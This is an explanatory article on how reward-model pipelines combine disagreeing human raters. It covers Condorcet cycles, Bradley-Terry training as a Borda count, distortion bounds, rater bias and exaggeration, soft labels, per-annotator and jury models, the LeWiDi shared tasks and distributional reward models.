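If three raters judge a response on three criteria, each may fail it on a different one. Each criterion then passes by two votes to one, so a pipeline that votes on criteria first gives the response full marks. If a response must meet every criterion to pass, a pipeline that asks each rater for an overall verdict gets three rejections. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can arise when a panel of judges votes on each legal question separately. Averaging avoids it if the reward is the share of criteria met, because the mean is 2/3 whether the pipeline averages over raters or criteria first. With an all-or-nothing rubric, the developer has to decide whether a response should satisfy most raters on each criterion or satisfy most raters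 overall.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that comparisons between responses can conflict in a similar way. Suppose one rater ranks three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each rater is consistent, yet two out of three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is a Condorcet cycle. Giving each response a single reward can't reproduce it, because X's reward would have to be both above and below Z's.

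### What pooled comparisons compute

A reward model trained on comparisons has to settle such conflicts, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how the standard method, Bradley-Terry training, does it. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the objective the rater was following. They represent how good a response is for a particular rater as a number, called a utility.

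Halpern and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over the other responses and over the raters. This holds because, when training can no longer improve the rewards, the average win rate that the formula predicts for each response equals its average win rate in the data. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards are in the same order as the observed win rates.

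The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each response. Real reward models share parameters across responses, which can cause further errors. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which a reward model that is linear in fixed features gives a lower reward to the response that every rater prefers.

A win rate ignores how much a rater prefers the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Should it mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college? Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, while a few would benefit greatly. Suppose that mentioning the grant costs 80% of students 1 unit of utility and gives the other 20% a gain of 10. The average effect is

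0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

A model trained by regression on these utilities would learn to reward mentioning the grant. If students instead compared a response that mentions the grant with one that doesn't, they would vote 80 to 20 against the mention, and a model trained on those votes with Bradley-Terry would learn to reward leaving it out. The vote would be the same whether the low-income students gained 0.1 or 1,000 in utility.

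#### When the two methods agree

Theorem 3.2 gives a condition under which comparisons and regression rank responses alike. It concerns each rater's deviation, which is the rater's utility for a response minus the average over raters. If these deviations follow the same distribution for every response, are independent across responses and are well behaved near zero, then Borda count and average utility give the same ranking. Momentary errors may come close to satisfying this if raters are about equally careless with every response. Disagreement about taste usually won't, because some responses are contested and others aren't. In the grant example, one response splits the students into groups with very different stakes.

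Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case where raters disagreed about only some responses. They gave each response a value between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every rater's utility equaled that value. From 0.8 upward, half of the raters had a utility of twice the value and the other half had a utility of zero, so the average utility still equaled the value. When they trained a model on comparisons, its rewards closely followed the Borda counts instead of the average utilities.

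In this setup, comparisons heavily penalize contested responses, while the mean neither penalizes nor rewards them. The Borda count rises to 0.90 just below the 0.8 threshold and drops to 0.45 just above it, although the average utility hardly changes. The best contested response has an average utility of 1 but a Borda count of 0.55, the same Borda count as an uncontested response with an average utility of 0.45.

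Proposition 3.5 explains why. The two methods average different things:

expected utility = average over raters of the response's utility

Borda count = average over raters of the response's percentile among all responses

A percentile can't exceed 100%, so once a response is a rater's favorite, liking it even more doesn't raise its Borda count. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, the percentile changes quickly near the middle and slowly at the ends, so very strong likes and dislikes lose much of their weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always bad, since giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

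#### Dependence on the other responses

A percentile also depends on which other responses are in the data. Proposition 3.3 shows that this can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In the proof's example, response D has a utility of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest, for an average of 6. Response E has a utility of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the rest, for an average of 2.8, and response F has a utility of 2 for everyone. D beats both E and F with 60% of the votes, and E beats F with 90%, so the majority agrees with the averages on all three pairs. But if comparing a response with itself counts as half a win, the Borda counts are 0.57 for D, 0.60 for E and 0.33 for F. Bradley-Terry training would rank E first because it beats F so consistently.

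Without F, D would have the higher Borda count, since it beats E head to head. Adding F, the worst of the three responses, thus changes the order of D and E. Mean ratings don't have this problem, at least if raters score each response on its own merits. Halpern and colleagues discuss a related weakness, in which adding near-copies of one response can change the rewards of the others even though nobody's preferences have changed. This matters for language models because they often write many versions of the same answer.

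According to Halpern and colleagues, taking a majority vote on each pair before training replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. In the example, D then comes first with two wins, so discarding the vote shares happens to restore the order of the averages. Discarding them wouldn't help in the grant example, where the majority votes for the response with the lower average utility.

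#### What no method can recover

Theorem 3.4 shows that, in general, no algorithm can find the average utilities from the same comparisons. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everyone, and the raters split into two equal halves over a second response. In one population, the second response is worth 3 to one half and −1 to the other, for an average of 1. In another population, it is worth 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50-50 when comparing the two responses. An algorithm that uses only comparisons must give the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them.

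This proof assumes that raters always choose the response they prefer. Real raters are less consistent, and their inconsistency can indicate how strongly they feel. Suppose students in the grant example follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The 80% who lose 1 unit would then choose the response with grant information 27% of the time, and the 20% who gain 10 would choose it almost always. That response's overall win rate would rise from 20% to 42%, so it would still lose. If all students were ten times less sensitive to differences in utility, it would win 53% of comparisons and get the higher reward. When choices are very noisy, the chance of choosing a response differs from 50% almost in proportion to the strength of the preference, so averaging choices is almost the same as averaging utilities.

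### How much average utility comparisons can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) turns this into a measure of how badly a training method can do. It assumes that each user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that users choose according to a Bradley-Terry formula with sensitivity β. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, calculated for the worst-case population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the achievable average utility.

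If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited users. At β = 1 this is about 1.08, so little is lost. At β = 5 it is 2.53. A user with the largest possible difference in utility then chooses the better response 99.3% of the time.

The proof uses a small minority with a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for everything else. The majority has a utility of 0 for the special response and a tiny utility for each of the others. Gölz and colleagues choose these numbers so that every response wins exactly half of its comparisons. With β = 5 and a minority of 1%, the special response has an average utility of 0.01 and the others about 0.004. The comparisons don't show which response is special, so any method can only pick it by chance.

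Bradley-Terry training does worse than this limit. Its distortion at β = 5 is between 2.5 and 6.4 when the policy is free to choose any response. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in comparisons, without assigning a reward to each response. If the responses form a cycle like X, Y and Z, the resulting policy mixes them.

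Developers usually keep the trained policy close to the model they started from, and under this restriction the distortion of Bradley-Terry training can grow exponentially with β. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most users love one response, but the starting model almost never writes it. That model mainly writes two others, one that most users like slightly and one that a tiny minority loves. Nearly all comparisons pair one of these two with the popular response. The minority's favorite wins slightly more often in those comparisons, so it gets the higher reward of the two. The policy has to stay too close to the starting model to write the popular response, so it ends up writing the minority's favorite. This error favors a small group at the expense of most users, the reverse of the grant example.

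The construction requires comparison data that differ greatly from the starting model's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion gets when the data match those outputs.

Distortion describes the worst population, and it may be much lower on ordinary data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, estimated it from real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person and then checked the learned policies against other people's ratings. The simulated choices contained no noise, so the theory gave no guarantee. They measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.28 for Nash learning, 1.12 for serving all four coffees equally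 often and 1.08 for a policy that could serve different groups different coffees.

A loss of this size is noticeable but far from catastrophic. The study kept every policy fairly close to an even mix of the coffees, which limits how badly any of them could do. Learning from everyone's pooled comparisons raised the population's average welfare but made several groups worse off, so the even mix did better for the worst-off group.

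Asking each rater for slightly more information could avoid some of the loss. With one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split between two strongly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person are enough to tell the two apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose reward models that predict a distribution of utilities for each response.

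### Whether ratings from different people can be added up

The argument for averaging ratings assumes that a rating measures utility, but a five-point scale limits how much intensity a rater can express. Suppose every student in the grant example would give a 4 to a response that omits the grant information. When the response includes it, the 80% who find it a nuisance give a 3, and the 20% who badly need it can give only a 5. The mean falls from 4 to 3.4, so regression on ratings gives the same wrong result as the vote.

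Changing the starting ratings doesn't solve this. If 80% of raters lower their score by a full point, the mean loses 0.8. The other 20% can raise their scores by at most 4 points, which adds at most 0.8, so they can never outweigh the majority on this scale, however much they benefit. The mean can favor the grant only if some of the majority find the nuisance too small to change their rating.

The mean also treats every step on the scale as equally large. Suppose the step from 4 to 5 is worth three of the other steps, so that "excellent" should count as 7. B's mean would then rise to 3.8, above C's 3.4, even though the raters' opinions were the same. Medians are less sensitive to the size of the steps because they depend only on the order of the labels.

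#### Strict and lenient raters

People also use the same scale differently. *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018) models each rater with two numbers, a bias and a precision. For example, an annotator can be very precise but consistently give scores that are too high. Those scores are useful once the bias is known, but they push a plain average too high. Model judges have biases too. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated the severity of human and model raters of hate speech, where a less severe rater gives higher hate ratings to the same comments. All the language models it tested were less severe than the median human. If a dataset averaged people and models together, a comment would get a higher hate score just because more of its raters were models.

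A rater's constant bias does no harm if the same raters score every response. The bias shifts all the means equally, and GRPO removes that shift when it subtracts the group's mean reward. But large annotation projects divide the work among hundreds of people, so one response may get three strict raters and another three lenient ones. If strict raters score 1 point below average and lenient ones 1 point above, the mean scores of two equally good responses would differ by 2 points.

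Subtracting each rater's average score before combining scores corrects for differences in strictness if all raters saw similar responses. If they didn't, a rater who got a bad batch would look strict, and the correction would make those responses look better than they are.

Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use, and this is harder to correct. Suppose one rater gives two responses a 5 and a 1, and another gives them a 2 and a 3. The means are 3.5 and 2, so the first rater decides the ranking. If a developer rescales each rater's scores to have the same spread, the two responses tie. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the first rater used the extremes. If it was only a habit, rescaling gives both people equal influence. But if the first rater cared much more, rescaling discards the information about intensity that was the main argument for using ratings. A developer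 can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, because both produce the same numbers.

Pooling comparisons removes differences in how raters use the scale by discarding the intensity of their preferences. A rater's percentiles are the same whether the original scores run from 1 to 5 or from 3 to 4, so the Borda count needs no correction for strictness or spread. Someone who doubts that utilities can be compared between people has a reason to prefer the Borda count, and also a reason to doubt that distortion is meaningful, since distortion is calculated by adding up utilities across users.

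#### Exaggeration

If strong ratings have more influence, raters who want to affect the result have a reason to exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which a rater thinks a response deserves a 3. Reporting 3 would make the mean 5, but the rater can pull it down to 4 by reporting a lower score. This would happen if the ratings were 6, 6 and 3 and the rater changed the 3 to a 0. The median would be 6 either way. A rater who only wants to bring the median closer to their honest rating never benefits from lying.

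A bounded scale limits how much a single rater can distort the mean. One of five raters on a five-point scale can move it by at most 0.8. This bound keeps low-income students from expressing how much the grant matters to them, but it also limits the influence of a rater who pretends to be outraged.

Comparisons don't remove the incentive to lie. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, voters can gain by misreporting under the Borda count. A rater who wants one response to win can mark its strongest rival as worse than every other response, which lowers the rival's win rate. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives voters a reason to misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers approximate protection by estimating a separate reward model for each rater and combining them with a cautious form of the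 median. It proves a limit on what a rater can gain by lying, and the limit shrinks as the amount of data grows.

How much this matters depends on who the raters are. Crowd workers who rate hundreds of responses for pay have little reason to care how the model turns out. Users who rate a chatbot they rely on may care a great deal, especially about political or religious topics. A median is safer than a mean for these users' ratings, but it would also discard the gains of the students who need the grant. If all students start from the same rating and 80% then rate the response one point lower, the median falls by one point no matter how much the other 20% gain.

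## Keeping disagreement in the labels: soft labels and models of individual raters

Taking the mean or median of a response's ratings loses information about how the raters disagreed. A developer can keep that information by recording what share of raters gave each rating, or by training a model to predict each rater's judgment separately.

### From ratings to shares

Five raters scored response B 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Its soft label, the share of raters who gave each score from 1 to 5, is (0.4, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.4). Response A, which everyone scored 3, has the soft label (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Both responses have a mean score of 3, but their soft labels are very different.

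A model that learns soft labels has one output for each point on the scale, and a function called softmax converts these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Let q₁ to q₅ be the shares of raters and p₁ to p₅ the model's probabilities. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + … + q₅ log p₅)

Another common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, where ratings that nobody gave count as zero:

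KL divergence = q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + … + q₅ log(q₅/p₅) = cross-entropy − entropy of q

The entropy of q depends only on the ratings, so training can't change it, and both losses lead to the same model. A perfect prediction for B has a KL divergence of 0 and a cross-entropy of 1.05.

For either loss, the gradient with respect to rating k's output before softmax is pₖ − qₖ. Suppose the model starts by giving every rating a probability of 0.2, and a developer who wants a single label for B breaks the tie between 1 and 5 by choosing 5.

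| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with B's soft label | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Gradient with the single label 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Training moves each output against its gradient. With the soft label, it therefore raises the outputs for 1 and 5 and lowers those for 2 and 4, until the probabilities match the share of raters who chose each score. With the single label, it raises only the output for 5 and lowers the output for 1, although just as many raters chose 1 as 5. Training continues in this direction until the model assigns all the probability to 5.

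Training on B's five ratings one at a time gives the same average gradient as training on the soft label. Unlike the squared-error model in the previous section, this model can learn the spread of the ratings because it has an output for each possible rating.

Soft labels also work for comparisons. If three of four raters prefer one response, a Bradley-Terry model can be trained to predict a 75% chance of that choice, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1. If the raters split evenly, training pulls the two rewards together. Training on the majority label instead would push the rewards apart without limit.

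Pairs that raters disagree on can still be useful training data. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs of summaries. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model, but a set with a range of agreement levels did better than the set with the highest agreement. Removing every contested pair could therefore make the reward model worse.

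### What shares leave out

Like the mean, a soft label doesn't record who gave which rating. Suppose another response has the same shares as B, but the people who gave B a 1 gave this one a 5, and those who gave B a 5 gave this one a 1. The soft labels are identical, so a model trained on them can't learn that the two responses appeal to different people. A soft label also looks the same whether it comes from five raters or 500.

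With few raters, the shares are rough estimates. If a share p of all possible raters would give some rating, the share among n randomly chosen raters has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.4, this is 0.28 with three raters, 0.22 with five and 0.05 with 100.

Suppose B's shares held for the whole population, with 40% giving it a 1, 20% a 3 and 40% a 5. Three random raters would miss at least one of the two opposed camps 42% of the time, and five would 16% of the time. Small samples also understate disagreement on average. The variance of B's ratings is 3.2 in this population but would average only 2.1 among three raters.

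In training, the gradient contains the shares themselves, so if raters are assigned at random, errors in opposite directions cancel out over many similar responses. With enough data, a model can therefore predict the shares for a response better than that response's three ratings do. This cancellation does not help a filter that processes each response's ratings separately, or a test that compares predictions with observed shares.

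Extra ratings are expensive. With a budget of 3,000 ratings, developers can have three raters judge each of 1,000 responses, or 15 raters judge each of 200. Aroyo and Welty found that distributions stabilized at 15 raters. For training, covering more responses is favored because errors cancel out across them. Buying many ratings per response makes more sense for a small test set.

### One output per rater

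A model can learn who disagrees if it predicts each rater's labels separately. *Dealing with Disagreements*, a paper by researchers at Google and the University of Southern California, adds a separate output layer for each annotator to BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The loss for a text includes only the annotators who labeled it, but every text helps train the shared part of the model. The model predicts every annotator's label for a new text, and a developer can combine these predictions in any way.

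The researchers tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators labeled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. They used F1, which combines precision and recall into a score of up to 100, to measure how well each model predicted the majority vote.

| Model | F1 for the majority vote | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
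| Shared model with an output layer per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |

Predicting each annotator's labels first may help because majority labels can be inconsistent. If two posts contain the same insult but different annotators label them, the majority label can be hate speech for one post and not for the other, even though every annotator was consistent. The separate models probably did worst because each could learn from only one annotator's examples.

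The shared model did worse than a model trained on majority labels for four of six emotions in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labeled by 82 people. Many annotators had contributed too few labels, and some had never marked a given emotion as present. When the researchers kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, the shared model did better on four of the six emotions, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

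The variance of the predicted labels also tracked disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. But a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, so a developer who only needs to know which responses annotators will disagree about doesn't need a separate output for each annotator.

Per-rater models raise a privacy problem because they are profiles of people's opinions. The researchers warn about this for sensitive subjects such as hate speech, especially when there are few annotators. They also warn that selecting outputs by how well they predict the majority could remove the views the method was meant to keep.

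### Choosing whose predicted ratings count

Once a model can predict each rater's scores, a developer can choose which raters to count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for doing this and tests it on toxic comments. The developer specifies the traits of each juror, such as gender, race or political affiliation, for a jury of, say, twelve. The system then draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages their scores. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median of their averages, so bad predictions for a few people have little effect.

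Suppose the two people who gave response B a 1 are over 60 and the other three raters are younger. The older raters' mean is 1 and the younger raters' mean is 4.33. A jury with half its seats for each group would give B about 2.67, compared with the plain mean of 3. The result is still an average, but the developer has chosen the groups' weights, which in ordinary averaging depend on who happened to sign up as a rater.

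The dataset contained 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. Most annotators had rated only about 20 comments, far too few to train an output layer for each annotator. Gordon and colleagues borrowed a method from film recommendation, where a system learns a short list of numbers for each viewer and predicts missing ratings from those of viewers with similar tastes. Their model combined such a list for each annotator with information about the annotator's groups and the text of the comment.

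On comments left out of training, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard model that made one prediction for everybody was off by 0.90. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so group membership alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Two people with the same race, gender and politics often rate a comment differently, so a model that relies on those traits will stereotype them.

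The standard model was also less accurate for some groups than others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 moderators whose juries they analyzed gave non-White people a share of seats 2.9 times their share of the dataset's annotators. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of those differences may come from the new model rather than the juries' composition.

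A developer who sets up a jury has to defend its composition, because the method doesn't determine which composition is right. The composition could even change with the subject, for instance by reserving seats for women when a comment is about women. A model also predicts the jurors' votes, and if it is wrong about a small group, a developer may believe the group's views are represented when they aren't.

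### Grouping raters by their judgments

Grouping raters gives the model more data for each prediction. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, form groups from the ratings, so they need no demographic information. They calculate how much each pair of annotators agrees on the items both labeled, use a clustering algorithm to group annotators who agree, and take a majority vote within each group. For example, eleven annotators of Nigerian Pidgin posts formed groups of three, three and five.

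Belay and colleagues tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They report better classification than with majority labels or a model of each annotator. But they scored the models against the majority vote, so the gains don't show that the groups captured minority views better. They also based the number of groups on the smallest number of annotators per item, usually three, rather than on the number of distinct views in the data.

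#### Reward models for countries

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. They use comparisons from PRISM and start from a general reward model. First they filter out most pairs where the general model already agrees with the rater. They then weight each remaining pair by

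weight = exp((general reward of chosen response − general reward of rejected response) / β)

with a maximum of 1. With β = 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.61 if the general model favors the rejected response by 0.5, and only 0.05 if it favors it by 3.

Oh and colleagues thus give the least weight to the raters who depart most from the consensus, arguing that their labels are more likely to be errors. Suppose 10% of labels are random clicks, half of which contradict the general model. A contradicting label then has an 89% chance of being real if 45% of the country's real preferences on similar pairs also contradict the model, but only a 26% chance if 2% do.

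The argument assumes that a country's real disagreements become rarer as the general consensus becomes stronger. That may be true of most prompts, but not where a whole community sees something differently. If 90% of a country's raters found a joke offensive even though the general model strongly favored it, a label against the joke would have a 94% chance of being real, but the formula would still give the label almost no weight. Having the same people rate such pairs again would show how often this happens.

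The gains were small. With a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, ordinary training on all of a country's comparisons predicted 62.1% of held-out choices on average, and the new method predicted 62.7%, or 63.4% after tuning. With the larger Tülu 3 reward model, the best version reached 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. Filtering without the weights reduced accuracy to 46.9%, worse than guessing. Those models had trained only on cases where the country's choices differed from the general model's predictions, so they probably learned to predict the opposite in every case.

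Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a national model can hide minorities within each country. A developer also has to decide what to do with seven rewards for one response. They could give each user their own country's model or combine the rewards, for example by using the lowest.

#### Mixtures of reward models

A mixture model learns several reward functions without being told which rater belongs to which group. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, built one for simulated robots, where people compare two clips of movement. Four "experts" each score a clip, and another part of the network decides how much weight each score gets:

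reward = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + g₃r₃ + g₄r₄

The weights g add up to 1 and depend on the clip.

Yuan and colleagues trained the mixture and a similar single-expert model on labels from 10, 25, 50 and 100 annotators, keeping the number of comparisons the same. They then used each reward model to train robot controllers and compared the robots' performance. The difference was negligible with 10 annotators, but with 100, the mixture averaged 84.3 on a normalized score for walking and running tasks, compared with 77.4 for the single expert.

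Yuan and colleagues conclude that the mixture handles diverse preferences better, but it may just handle errors better. When they flipped another 30% of the labels at random, the mixture kept 88% of its original score and the single expert kept 74%. Random flips don't reflect anyone's preferences, and labels from 100 people probably contain more errors of this kind than labels from 10. The mixture's weights also depend only on the clip, not on who is judging it. If two people disagree about the same clip, the model still gives it one reward, so it can't represent their disagreement.

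### The Learning with Disagreements tasks

Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) has compared these methods on common data. The first edition was part of SemEval, an annual set of competitions in language processing. It combined six datasets of text and images, only one of which, on humor, was subjective. More than 100 teams downloaded the data, but few submitted predictions. The 2023 edition focused on subjective tasks, such as detecting misogyny and hate speech in text, and received submissions from 30 teams.

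*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the Learning with Disagreements shared task, in which 15 teams took part. In the soft-label task, teams predicted the share of raters who gave each label, and in the perspectivist task, they predicted each rater's label.

| Dataset | Judgment | Items | Pool of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | How sarcastic a reply is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
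| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 |
| Par | Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 4 |

Earlier editions scored soft labels by cross-entropy, which ignores the order of a scale. If every rater gave a 5, a model that splits its prediction evenly between 4 and 5 gets the same cross-entropy as one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5. The organizers therefore used the Wasserstein distance for the two datasets with scales, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to match the ratings. In this example, the distance is 0.5 points for the first model and 2 for the second. For the other two datasets, they used the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares.

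In the perspectivist task, the organizers used the share of wrong labels for categories, and the average distance from the true rating, divided by the range of the scale, for the others. The baselines were random predictions and always predicting the most frequent label or distribution from the training data. Lower scores are better:

| Dataset | Soft labels: best system | Soft labels: most frequent | Soft labels: random | Individual raters: best system | Individual raters: most frequent | Individual raters: random |
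|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| MultiPICo | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Par | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| VariErr NLI | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

The improvements were largest for Par and VariErr NLI, where the same four people rated nearly every item and wrote explanations for their labels. The best systems used those explanations, which many rating datasets don't have. On MultiPICo, which is more like having a large crowd rate tone, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, while always guessing the more common answer got 31.6% wrong.

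Part of the remaining error in the soft-label task is sampling error, which no system can remove, because MultiPICo has only about five raters per reply. If the population were evenly split on a reply, a model that predicted exactly 50-50 would still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.375 from the shares among five raters. If the split were 80-20, a model that predicted it exactly would have an average distance of 0.26. The winning score of 0.422 may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

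The Opt-ICL system came first overall in both tasks. Its developers trained a language model on more than 40 datasets with varied human judgments, including individual users' preferences between chatbot answers (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025), and then on each competition dataset. To predict a rater's label, the model uses as many of that person's earlier judgments as fit into the prompt. Like the second- and third-place systems, Opt-ICL combines its predictions for individual raters into soft labels. The second-place system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), used about ten examples from each rater.

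Opt-ICL gained a lot from raters' past judgments and almost nothing from their demographic details. This fits the result from jury learning that group traits explain only a small part of how people rate. But one team using a smaller model found that nationality and ethnicity helped.

Models can also predict the shares well without predicting individuals. A team called PromotionGo trained models directly on MultiPICo's soft labels, with no information about the raters, and scored 0.428, statistically tied with Opt-ICL's 0.422. Ignatev and colleagues also consider direct training on soft labels promising. For a reward that depends only on the distribution of ratings, this training is simpler and avoids building profiles of people. Per-rater predictions are worth the added complexity and profiling if the developer wants to change whose ratings count.

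Every rater in the 2025 test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems predict the ratings of new people. This matters more if the panel is supposed to represent all users, because accurate predictions for 872 raters are weak evidence of accuracy for people who differ from them. If the reward comes from a fixed panel, the model only has to predict how known people would rate new responses.

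## Reward models that predict a distribution of ratings

Nobody has rated the responses that a policy writes during training, so a pipeline can account for rater disagreement about them only if the reward model predicts that disagreement from the text. A distributional reward model does this by predicting a distribution of possible ratings for each response. Most designs keep the language model that reads the prompt and response, and change only the final layers and the loss.

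The designs differ in how they represent the spread. Response B has ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, so a perfect prediction for it would be:

| Design | Ideal output for response B |
|---|---|
| One number | 3 |
| Mean and variance | mean 3, variance 3.2 |
| Categorical | 40% for 1, 20% for 3, 40% for 5 |
| Quantile | 1 at the 10% point, 3 at the 50% point, 5 at the 90% point |
| Diffusion | random draws, such as 5, 1, 1, 3, 5 |

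### Why one number can't show disagreement

A reward model that outputs one number could still help spot disagreement if it gave similar rewards to two responses whenever raters were divided over them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a model trained by squared error on HelpSteer2 scores. When the model was trained on majority labels, the two rewards differed by an average of 1.57 points if no rater rejected the majority's choice and 0.86 if most raters saw a tie. When raters significantly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreed pairs than to the gap for ties. Training on every rater's label shrank the gaps for agreed pairs and ties to 0.68 and 0.34, but the gap for agreed pairs was still about twice the gap for ties.

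Even when every label is kept, comparison data can't distinguish an even split between strongly opposed raters from shared indifference. In both cases each response wins half the time, so a Bradley-Terry model gives the two responses equal rewards. A model with one output per response couldn't represent the difference even if the data showed it.

*Beyond the Binary* (2024) keeps the single output and changes the loss. It uses synthetic judgments to estimate how much users would disagree about a pair, then adds a margin term based on that estimate. The margin sets how far apart the two rewards should be, so it can stop the model from strongly favoring one response in a contested pair. But a small gap can still mean that raters are split or that they have no strong preference. Soft labels have the same limitation in a Bradley-Terry model, since they can only shrink the gap.

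### Learning a spread from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two models that learn a spread from ordinary comparisons. Their mean-and-variance model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, which describe a bell curve (a Gaussian) of utilities. The predicted chance that a rater prefers X to Y is

P(X preferred to Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice.

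The categorical model instead assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced utility values. It predicts the probability that X is chosen over Y by adding the probability that X's value is higher to half the probability that the values are equal. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual choice.

A model can't infer the spread of a response's ratings from a single 50-50 split, but it may be able to infer it from the response's results against several others. In the simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, raters disagreed only about responses with an average utility of 0.8 or more, which half of them valued at zero. One of these responses with an average utility of 0.9 therefore wins half its comparisons with a response worth 0.1 and half with one worth 0.7. A response that raters agreed on couldn't do both, because if it tied with the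 0.1 response, it would lose to the 0.7 response. Both models correctly predicted high variance for responses with an average utility above 0.8. Real preference datasets rarely compare one response with many others, so the model has to infer the pattern from similar responses.

#### Measuring hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the predicted spreads to measure how much hidden context a whole dataset contains:

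r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance)

The variance of the means measures how much responses differ from one another, and the average predicted variance measures how much utilities differ for the same response. For responses A, B and C, the two values are about 0.04 and 1.55, so r² is 0.02. Nearly all the variation in those ratings comes from raters disagreeing about the same response.

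They tested r² on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Raters chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the more harmless response in the other. The models that used both halves were trained without information about which instruction a rater had followed.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
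| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

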